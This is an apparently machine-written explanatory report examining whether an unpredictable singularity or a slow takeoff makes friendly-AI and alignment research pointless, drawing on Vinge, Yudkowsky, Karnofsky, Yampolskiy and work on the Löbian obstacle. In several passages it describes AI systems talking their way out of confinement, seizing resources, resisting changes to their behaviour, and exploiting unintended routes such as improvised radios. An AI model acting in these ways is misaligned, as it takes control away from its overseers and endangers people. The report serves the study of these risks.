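# Does an unpredictable singularity make friendly AI research irrelevant, and does that research depend on a fast takeoff?

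## The argument and the terms it uses

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. It grew out of friendly AI, a smaller research programme of the 2000s. The founders of that programme expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, and wanted the first such machines to have goals that are good for people. Many of these founders called the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and the period after it, the singularity.

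Critics have long doubted that friendly AI research can do any good, often for two reasons. The first is that nobody can predict what follows a singularity, so nobody can prepare for it. The second is that the research makes sense only if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time, which they think unlikely. Defenders answer that the research requires neither a prediction of what follows a singularity nor a sudden leap in AI ability. The dispute is hard to judge while "singularity" and "fast takeoff" each refer to several different claims, so the terms need defining first.

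### Three claims under one word

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the term because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As part of his evidence, he cited science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now placed it in the near future. Vinge could only compare what would happen a month or two after the event to the rise of humankind.

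Vinge built on the work of I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, Good (1966) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He added, in a passage Vinge quotes, that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is the condition that friendly AI research addresses.

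By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), sorted them into three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each (Yudkowsky 2007).

Accelerating change is the school of thought associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have already experienced, but the recent past is a poor guide because technological advances speed up later ones. The strong claim adds that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to the reference page on the term at LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place.

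Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind, weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds exist is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that knowing what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as smart as it is, just as knowing where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move requires playing chess at its level.

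Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The strong version claims that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. The outcome depends heavily on whether that average is above one. At an average of 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 117 improvements in the fiftieth round alone, while at 0.9 the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total.

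The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky notes, but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 means predicting what smarter-than-human minds will have done by then, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after those minds take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, because "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about what smarter-than-human minds will do.

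The case against friendly AI research depends on the strong event horizon claim. The core claim is too weak to support it, because a future stranger than most science fiction could still be predictable in the one respect that matters here, whether people fare well. The strong claim was already disputed in September 1998, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with Vinge on the Extropians mailing list about whether posthumans are understandable at all.

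Vinge probably did not hold the strong claim without exceptions, since his 1993 paper makes several predictions about superhuman minds. He thought that nobody could keep one locked up, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He also thought that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. These predictions are reasons to despair of friendly AI, but they depend on knowing something about such minds.

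### Friendly AI and its successor

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls a utility function "Friendly" if it is "reasonably harmonious with what humans want". A utility function is the score by which a system ranks possible outcomes. The argument for worrying is that people value only a tiny subset of what is possible, so a function that nobody has chosen with great care will almost certainly favor outcomes outside that subset. The post presents this argument while explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors.

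An unfriendly AI in this sense need not hate anyone. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI risk, gave the example of people who burn down a forest to build houses without bearing a grudge against the animals in it. The programme was still unfinished in 2007, when Sotala conceded in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* that "Friendliness" had no exact definition. He pointed to an informal proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would work out what all humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would then steer gradually towards that.

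The older programme also assumed self-improvement. In a passage that Sotala reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that friendly AI "requires repeated cycles of recursive self-improvement that precisely preserve a stable optimization target". On this view, researchers had to find a design whose goals would survive as the AI repeatedly rewrote itself. A critic who doubted that AI would ever rewrite itself had some reason to think the work was pointless.

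By September 2022 Sotala had added a notice to the top of the old page saying that nobody even uses the term "friendly AI" any more. Its successor, alignment research, covers any AI system that might pursue goals its designers did not intend, whether or not it alters its own code. A criticism that applies to the 2007 programme may therefore not apply to most alignment research.

### What a fast takeoff might be

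Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Older texts call these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. These terms refer only to duration, but people who argue about fast takeoff usually have three other properties in mind too. None of these four properties guarantees any of the others.

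The speed of a takeoff is how much calendar time it takes, and a discontinuity is a jump off the earlier trend. A fast takeoff does not require a discontinuity. If a system's abilities doubled every week, the takeoff might be over within months and would still follow a smooth curve.

A takeoff is concentrated if a single project leaves everyone else behind. In its later use, "foom" means a takeoff that is both fast and concentrated, in which one initially small project outgrows the rest of the world combined. A takeoff could also be fast without being concentrated, for example if it happened in a dozen companies at once and none of them got far ahead.

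Self-improvement means that AI does the research which produces better AI. Writers often treat it as the cause of speed, but the link depends on the numbers. Sotala repeats a hypothetical schedule in which the first AI takes two years to develop the second, which takes one year to develop the third, which takes six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years for the entire series. Suppose instead that each generation needs nine tenths of the time of the one before. The sum is then 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 years. If each generation needs just as long as the last, because the problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better, the AI improves itself for ever at an even pace. One feedback loop thus gives four years, twenty years or no runaway at all, and even the four-year case counts as slow by the definition above. (Someone who lived through its last few months, when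 generation followed generation within days and then hours, would probably call it an explosion all the same.)

Takeoff can also be fast without self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an "extremely sharp and local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement", which would follow if there is a simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet and that needs very little further research once found. The phrase "intelligence explosion" also no longer necessarily means overnight change. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* uses it for AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years.

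So the claim that "a fast takeoff is unlikely" is incomplete unless it specifies which property is unlikely. For example, having many rival AI companies is evidence against concentration, but it has little bearing on whether the takeoff will last six months or sixteen years.

### The argument in numbered steps

No one writer has set the whole argument out, so what follows is the author's reconstruction. It has two limbs.

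The unpredictability limb:

1. Nobody can predict what follows a singularity.
2. Research cannot usefully shape what nobody can predict.
3. So research on making AI friendly is irrelevant to what follows a singularity.

The takeoff limb:

4. Research on making AI friendly matters only if there is a fast takeoff.
5. A fast takeoff is unlikely.
6. So the research has little point.

Either of the two objections to friendly AI research would be enough on its own if it were sound. The objection from unpredictability, if correct, would make the research useless at any speed of takeoff, and the objection about takeoff would still hold even if we had perfect foresight. A defender of the research therefore has to find a false premise in each.

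The two parts of the argument can also fail separately. Showing that certain facts about superhuman AI are predictable would remove premise 1 without weakening the part about takeoff. Premise 4 would fail if someone showed that misaligned AI is dangerous even when it arrives over thirty years, but nothing about predictability would follow from that.

Vinge's own position shows how the unpredictability part of the argument can fail at premise 2. He accepted most of premise 1, yet wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off. He added that it may be unclear which small push is the right one. That is a real worry about how to do the research, but premise 2 requires a stronger claim.

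Premise 1 is also ambiguous about what can't be predicted. Someone can know that a stronger chess player will win without knowing which moves that player will make, which is called Vingean uncertainty. Premise 1 has to exclude both kinds of knowledge.

The conclusion of the takeoff part of the argument also does not strictly follow. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 5 percent, and research done now would cut the chance of disaster in that case by 2 percentage points. The research then lowers the overall chance of disaster by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Whether that is "little point" depends on what the research costs and how bad the disaster would be. For the conclusion to follow, premise 5 must mean that a fast takeoff is so unlikely that a sensible person would ignore it, which is much harder to defend than "less likely than not".

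The two parts of the argument also conflict somewhat. Takeoff starts at human-level AI, so most of it happens beyond Vinge's wall. A critic who holds that nobody can predict anything beyond that wall cannot consistently predict that takeoff will be slow. The critic can offer the two parts as alternatives ("even if I am wrong about prediction, the takeoff will be slow"), but cannot assert premises 1 and 5 together at full strength.

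### Who has argued this way

Karnofsky raised the takeoff part of the argument in a phone call on 10 May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the warnings of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) seriously. They edited a paraphrased transcript of the call and continued the discussion by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky asked how likely it was that a hard takeoff would happen as SIAI envisioned, "as it would need to in order to make SIAI's work relevant". The quoted clause is premise 4, which he stated in passing as if they already agreed on it.

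He then argued that for the research to matter, a super-intelligent machine would have to not only appear overnight but also get there by rewriting its own source code. As a counterexample he gave arithmetic, where computers overtook people practically overnight without any program rewriting itself, because engineers took a procedure they understood and ran it on better hardware. Someone might one day do the same for prediction in general. Karnofsky sketched an AI modeled on Google Maps that would take a goal from the user, predict the outcome of every available action, score the outcomes and report the best one, but never act. He allowed that a greedy or malicious owner could do terrible things with such a machine, but said that owner would have no use for friendliness research.

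Tallinn answered that a program able to predict that well could also predict which changes to its own code would improve it, and that its developers would be tempted to ask. He added that a trivial extra program that kept querying the adviser and carrying out its answers would turn it into an agent. He then disputed premise 4, writing that computer emulations of human brains do not improve themselves by default, and that there is still the question of "how to control/contain/align a mind that's more capable" than the people trying to stop it. Karnofsky replied only "Perhaps," and neither of them pursued the point, although it bears more than any other in the exchange on whether the research needs a fast takeoff.

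At the end of their exchange, Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as 99 percent confidence that the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) would be an adviser like Google Maps, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AI. Tallinn himself gave that combination less than a 10 percent chance, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position. He thought it more likely still that, before anyone built an AGI, people with narrow AI tools would redo the Institute's research far better and make the early work irrelevant. This is a separate objection, about when to do the research, and it would still stand without premise 4. It is also compatible with short timelines. Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10 percent or more, and Karnofsky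 did not find that unreasonable.

The question of unpredictability came up on the same call. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, found "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought the leading possibility was that the concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn had compared the research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky also gave substantial weight to the possibility that everyone had the whole framework wrong. Both men doubted the concepts in use in 2011, but neither claimed that superhuman AI is unpredictable in principle. Their doubt could therefore shrink as real systems became available to study, whereas the limit on prediction that Vinge described would remain.

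A commenter on LessWrong came closer to the full-strength version. Another participant had replied to the commenter's first statement that the claim that we can say nothing about AI is clearly false, that the claim that AI will surprise us is clearly true, and that it was unclear what lay between them. The commenter accepted the criticism and said instead that people are a very long way from being able to say anything worthwhile about AI, like a nineteenth-century weather forecaster trying to predict the following week. When pressed again, the commenter wrote that AI is so complex that its actual implementation will probably not just surprise us but "confound us". AI builders could therefore treat friendly AI research only as "hopeful pointers", though it was as worthwhile as other attempts to push understanding. This is a much weaker claim than "irrelevant", and it shows how hard premise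 1 is to maintain once someone asks exactly what it means.

The takeoff question came up again around the start of 2013 in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Joshua Fox, written with Sotala. The Institute then hoped to perfect a theory of friendliness and build an AI from it before anyone else built one. Fox thought that messier projects would finish first. He argued that relying entirely on pure theory could be right if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but nobody knew that it was. He therefore wanted imperfect safety measures for imperfect machines as well. He reasoned that a 10 percent chance of complete safety is worse than a 40 percent chance of a measure that is itself 40 percent safe (0.10 against 0.16 when multiplied out). The post thus ties one research strategy to a hard takeoff, but its argument doesn't affect the value of safety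 research in general.

Yudkowsky objected to the figure of 40 percent in the replies to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. If an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each change carries its own independent risk of warping the AI's goals, the risks accumulate until failure is nearly certain. With a risk of one in a billion per change, the goals survive with a probability of about 37 percent. With one in a hundred million, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. So a design that its inventor considers 40 percent safe may be close to 0 percent safe. The calculation depends on self-improvement but not on its speed, because a billion changes carry the same total risk over fifty years as over a week.

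Others in that discussion rejected premise 4. One of them argued that even under a very slow takeoff, AIs that nobody understands would not help build a friendly one, since nobody can debug a system without knowing what it should be aiming at. Such AIs would have control in the long run anyway, and they could get it through gradual growth, without an explosion. Fox replied that he had never meant to deny this. He thought the Institute's line of research was the most important one at either speed, and had asked only whether stopgaps should accompany it. In a different thread, a commenter drew a distinction that later debates have often blurred, arguing that the research is useful if unfriendly AI might be dangerous, but urgent only if a hard takeoff has some real probability, which the commenter put at about 2 percent.

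The economist Robin Hanson has since taken the opposite side, claiming that foom is the main reason for concern, so premise 4 still has a serious defender.

### The questions to settle

The report covers the premises in order, except that it discusses how likely a fast takeoff is before turning to whether the research depends on one.

1. What, if anything, can people predict about an AI smarter than they are? (Premise 1)
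2. If they can predict nothing useful, does that remove the reason to act? (Premise 2) Anyone who answers "nothing" to question 1 and "yes" here can stop, because the research is then irrelevant at any speed.
3. How likely is a fast takeoff, and which of its four properties is the estimate about? (Premise 5)
4. If AI improves over years or decades instead, would ordinary institutions such as courts, markets and governments keep it under control without alignment research? (Premise 4)
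5. Would a takeoff of that length leave people time to notice their mistakes and correct them? (Premise 4 again)
6. If some of the research survives these questions, which kinds are worth doing now, and which can wait for better tools?

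## Decide what can be predicted about an AI smarter than people

The usual argument for premise 1, that nobody can predict what follows a singularity, is the argument from Deep Blue that people cannot foresee the decisions of a machine smarter than they are.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned this argument into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

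The proof needs some limits. One reader of Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper and predict every move correctly. That would take far too long to be useful, but it means the proof applies only to people with limited time and no machine to help them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds another limit, claiming that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, because anyone who knows the basic strategy plays it perfectly.

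Within these limits the argument is sound, but its conclusion is about an AI's actions, and premise 1 is about their consequences. Yampolskiy avoids the usual error in this debate, which is to move from "nobody can predict the actions" to "nobody can predict anything". He claims that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that they can still do better than chance. He concludes that AI will never be 100 percent safe, but that people can still make it safer "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

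### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the difference. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. An advantage of 800 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and a world champion, gives E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) ≈ 0.99.

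Suppose an observer guesses each of the champion's moves correctly 40 percent of the time. The chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 0.4^40, or about 10^(−16). Even an observer who was right 90 percent of the time would guess them all in only about one game in 70. Yet either observer could predict the winner before the first move and almost always be right.

The result also becomes easier to predict as the player gets stronger. The expected score is 0.76 with an advantage of 200 rating points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. Meanwhile, the moves probably become harder for a weak observer to guess, a combination called Vingean uncertainty.

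An observer can predict the outcome of a champion's game well but the individual moves badly. Imagine a second player who picks every move at random, using the observer's own probabilities for what the champion would do. In any single position, the observer expects the same moves from both players with the same odds, but still expects the champion to win and the random player to lose, because the observer knows how the champion chooses. A strange move by the champion probably means that the champion has seen something good, while a strange move by the random player is probably a blunder.

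### What the chess example assumes

The observer in this example knows the stronger player's goal and the rules of the game, but an observer of a superhuman AI might know neither.

Suppose the observer thinks the champion is as likely to be trying to lose as to win. A player that good will nearly always manage to lose on purpose, so the expected score falls to about 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.5. The champion is as skilled as before, but the observer can no longer use that skill to predict who will win. If the observer is 90 percent sure that the champion wants to win, the expected score is about 0.89. So the observer can predict the result only as well as they know the champion's goal.

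This matters for the dispute because alignment research works on the goals of AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar conclusion in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom thought that superintelligences would have enough technology to make the world conform to their values, and that people could influence those values because people would create the superintelligences. To predict the world after the singularity, we might therefore only need to work out what values those creators will hold.

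Bostrom's shortcut works only if the creators succeed in giving the AI their own values, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. How well we can predict what happens after the singularity therefore depends partly on whether their research succeeds. This weakens premise 1 as an objection, because a critic who cites unpredictability as a reason not to do the research is assuming that it will fail, and needs a separate argument for that.

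Yampolskiy also worries about how an AI would reach its goal, which the chess example hides because a chess player's supporters care only about the result. Almost any real-world goal can be reached in many ways, and he thinks that most of them are unsafe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a case in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm (a program that evolves designs by trial and selection) to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone could have predicted that the output would oscillate, but probably nobody would have predicted that the algorithm would use a radio to achieve this.

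Unwanted side effects are a serious problem for anyone who knows only part of an AI's goal. But people care about those effects too, so a goal that leaves them out is incomplete. The objection therefore shows that researchers have to know not just one of the system's aims but also what it will sacrifice to achieve that aim. It gives no reason to think that the results are unpredictable whatever the goal is.

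The observer's knowledge of the rules is also less reliable outside chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody then knew the facts that explain why it works. An AI could likewise win in ways that people would not understand even if they saw the plan in advance. Even tic-tac-toe is no longer simple if the machine playing it can turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

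Not knowing the rules makes it hard to predict how an AI will reach its goal and how far it can get, but it matters less for predicting what the AI will try to bring about. Some limits also seem firm. People know chemistry and the physics behind it well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, an example Yampolskiy quotes. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures and thought it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI.

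Some predictions about a superintelligent system may hold even when nobody knows its goal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so such a system would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using. It would also have a reason to resist attempts to change its behavior. Someone who found an alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables were for carrying electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

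This prediction is weaker than the chess forecast because it comes from reasoning about what would be useful to an agent with open-ended goals. An AI with modest or short-lived goals might not fit it. (Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light has the same weakness.) But this prediction motivates much of the research. Anyone who defends premise 1 has to explain why it is uninformative, and the Deep Blue argument doesn't provide that explanation.

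### Limits that apply to the AI as well

Chaos theory supports a different argument for unpredictability, which doesn't depend on how smart the observer is. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so forecasts soon become useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as its main example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict a place's weather less accurately than its historical averages do.

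More intelligence helps surprisingly little here. If an initial error δ grows as δ·e^(t/τ), where τ is the time in which errors grow about 2.7-fold, the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, at

t = τ · ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring a chaotic system a thousand times more precisely extends how far ahead it can be predicted by only τ · ln(1000), or about 6.9τ, where τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives τ as typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons. So where a brain behaves chaotically, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would typically let an AI predict its exact activity for less than seven more seconds.

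A real objection to the chess example is that the stronger player does not win as reliably in every game. AI Impacts compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, machines have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody, including any possible AI, can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back. If the future after a singularity is like pinball, an observer who knows an AI's goal can predict much less about what will happen.

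An agent can often steer a system that it can't forecast. AI Impacts notes that a pinball player can do better by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. People can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do every day as the uncertainty grows. Chaos therefore rules out plans that rely on a long chain of exact predictions, such as taking over the world by saying one odd sentence to a keeper and setting off the right sequence of events, but it doesn't rule out plans that an AI keeps correcting as it watches what happens, which is how people get most things done.

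An observer can also often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that this does not always work, because in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically, and in others they depend on how the system started. Human history may be like this. If so, much about the world after a singularity is unpredictable for both people and AI, but so would the next century be without any AI.

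Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on smart contracts, raised a related objection to the whole idea of a singularity. He argued that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market and most aspects of the weather are ongoing, rolling singularities. Few people in the 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, and people in the 1440s did not foresee a society where almost everyone could read. He asked what was new about an unpredictable future.

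Szabo meant this as a criticism of people who expect a singularity, but it counts at least as much against premise 1. If superhuman AI is unpredictable only in the way markets and weather are, it is partly predictable. One of his readers replied that the stock market tends to rise over the long run, with occasional extreme swings, and that people argue about whether the planet will warm by a few degrees, not by anything up to a million. Markets even resemble Deep Blue in that an investor can't say where a share price will go next but can be fairly sure of not beating the market, because traders look for patterns and act on them, which tends to remove the patterns.

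The same reader thought that Vinge had something worse in mind, namely that after a singularity it may be unclear whether there will be any humans, or whether the economy will grow as before or suddenly much faster. This is a fair reply to Szabo, since people who can't forecast next week's weather still know that there will be an atmosphere. But the AI's goals would matter a great deal to whether humans survive. If the unpredictability is ordinary, people already live with it, and if it extends to the largest outcomes, the critic needs a better argument for that than the one from Deep Blue.

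### Systems without stable goals

The reply from chess is weakest when the AI has no fixed goal for people to know. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the goal of winning into the program. Developers train large language models on examples and rewards, then have to infer from the models' behavior what goals they pursue, if they consistently pursue any. Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in vague terms such as "make the world better".

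Suppose that before each of its 40 moves, a strong chess player had a 5 percent chance of forgetting which side it was on. It would get through a whole game without forgetting only about 13 percent of the time (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13), so an observer who knew its original goal and its rating would know rather little about the result. Arbital points out that even an AI less capable than a human can surprise people if it searches among options that they find hard to think about, and that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

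An AI that keeps changing its aims will find it hard to complete long projects, so the systems most able to change the world are likely to be those that keep a goal long enough to achieve it. The chess reply should therefore apply better as a system becomes more effective. This is only a tendency, though. An erratic system could still do great harm by accident, and a system could settle on an unexpected goal after its developers had stopped checking.

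So premise 1 is most plausible for AI whose goals are unstable or unknown. But unstable and unknown goals are also research problems, which is a difficulty for the critic. Finding out what a system is pursuing, and keeping its goals stable as it changes, would make the result more predictable without anyone having to predict its actions.

### Research that assumes unpredictable actions

Some research starts from Vinge's principle. In the 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about a successor smarter than itself. People face the same problem when they decide whether to run an AI. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers didn't know what it would play against Garry Kasparov, but switched it on because they understood how it searched for moves and could see that it was trying to win.

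The problem matters most if people build a moderately intelligent system that then designs a more intelligent one or rewrites itself. The outcome then depends on how well the original system (the "parent") judges its successor. The parent has to approve the successor's design without knowing what it would do in every situation. As Soares and Fallenstein explain, if the parent could work out all of the successor's actions in advance, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent.

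It could do so with a general statement. Instead of proving that the successor will do X and that X is safe, the parent would prove that *whatever* the successor does is safe. Suppose that both agents follow the same rule and act only when they have a proof, in the same formal system, that the action is safe. The parent might then reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if the system proves that the action is safe.
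2. Whatever the system proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Step 2 causes the trouble. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system proves "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1, and could then prove anything, including that every action is safe.

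So the parent can trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only when the parent can already prove this itself. It would then have to check the successor's actions one at a time, which it was trying to avoid. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The parent could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be more intelligent.

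*A simple model of the loebstacle* reduces the problem to a chain of agents, each of which can continue, quit or explode. Continuing earns a small reward and passes the choice to the next agent, quitting earns nothing, and exploding loses 10. The rewards halve at each step, so they can never make up for an explosion. The best outcome is for every agent to continue. But an agent should continue only if no later agent will explode, and the later agents act on whatever they can prove in the same system. To be sure that none of them will explode, the agent would need to prove that everything the system proves is true, which it can't do.

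### How far later work has got

Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. This seems safe enough, but it limits how far the machine can improve itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" into HOL4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Their method requires the system to accept without proof an extra axiom that very large infinite sets exist, or an infinite series of such axioms if the system replaces itself. They do not seem to have built a working proof checker inside the system, which a self-updating program would need.

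Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. Proving that one change preserves one property requires less than proving that all future reasoning will be sound.

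All this work concerns agents that act on proofs. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they thought formal proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning. The usual theory of rational choice does not help, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that such an agent can work out exactly what its rational future self will do, so it never has to trust anything it can't predict. The paper adds that the results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a certain threshold instead of looking for the best one.

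Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, extended the work to agents that maximize expected utility. They built on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their main result describes the kind of trust that Vinge's principle calls for. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow its usual decision rule. Under certain assumptions, this is enough for it never to strictly prefer changing itself.

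Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are very strong. Each change the agent makes to itself can affect what it does in only one situation and cannot set off further changes. The agent must also know exactly how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They call their results mathematical sketches and only conjecture that something similar holds for agents with limited computing power, which includes any agent that could be built.

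The original obstacle also remains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a limit on AI that improves itself. Instead of exact self-verification, it proposes a design that requires a system to trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. Demski and colleagues write that theorems of this kind "have a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

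## Decide whether an unpredictable outcome removes the reason to act

Even if premise 1 is true and nobody can say anything useful about the world after a singularity, the critic still needs premise 2, that research cannot usefully shape what nobody can predict. The economist Tyler Cowen has defended something close to premise 1, yet he supports the research.

### Radical agnosticism

Cowen made his case in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that most living Americans have never known a serious threat to American power or a truly radical change in technology, and that AI is about to bring such a change in technology. He argues that nobody can foresee the results, just as no one at the start of printing had any real idea what the press would lead to. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions,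 but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen allows that people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, if imperfectly, but he thinks nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term.

Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue with people who predict a high risk of extinction from AI on their own terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also suspects that arguing makes people's judgment worse. In his view, people become gloomier the longer they argue about an open future, because disaster is easy to describe and it is hard to see how a strange new society would hold together.

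Cowen's warning about long chains of argument that end in doom is reasonable, but it doesn't support his optimism. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make.

Cowen then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long calm is ending anyway. He argues that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI, so they should at least get AI's benefits. This is an argument against slowing AI down but not against making it safer. If everyone has to board a plane soon, they have more reason to pay mechanics to check it.

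Cowen seems to agree. In his Marginal Revolution post, right after recommending agnosticism, he says that he still favors "constructive work on the problem of alignment", as with every other technology, and that he has funded some of it. He doesn't explain how this fits with his agnosticism, but the comparison with other technologies suggests how it could. Engineers could fit safety valves to early steam boilers without being able to describe the industrial society of 1950, because they only had to know that boilers sometimes exploded and that valves made this less likely.

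### The safe uncertainty fallacy

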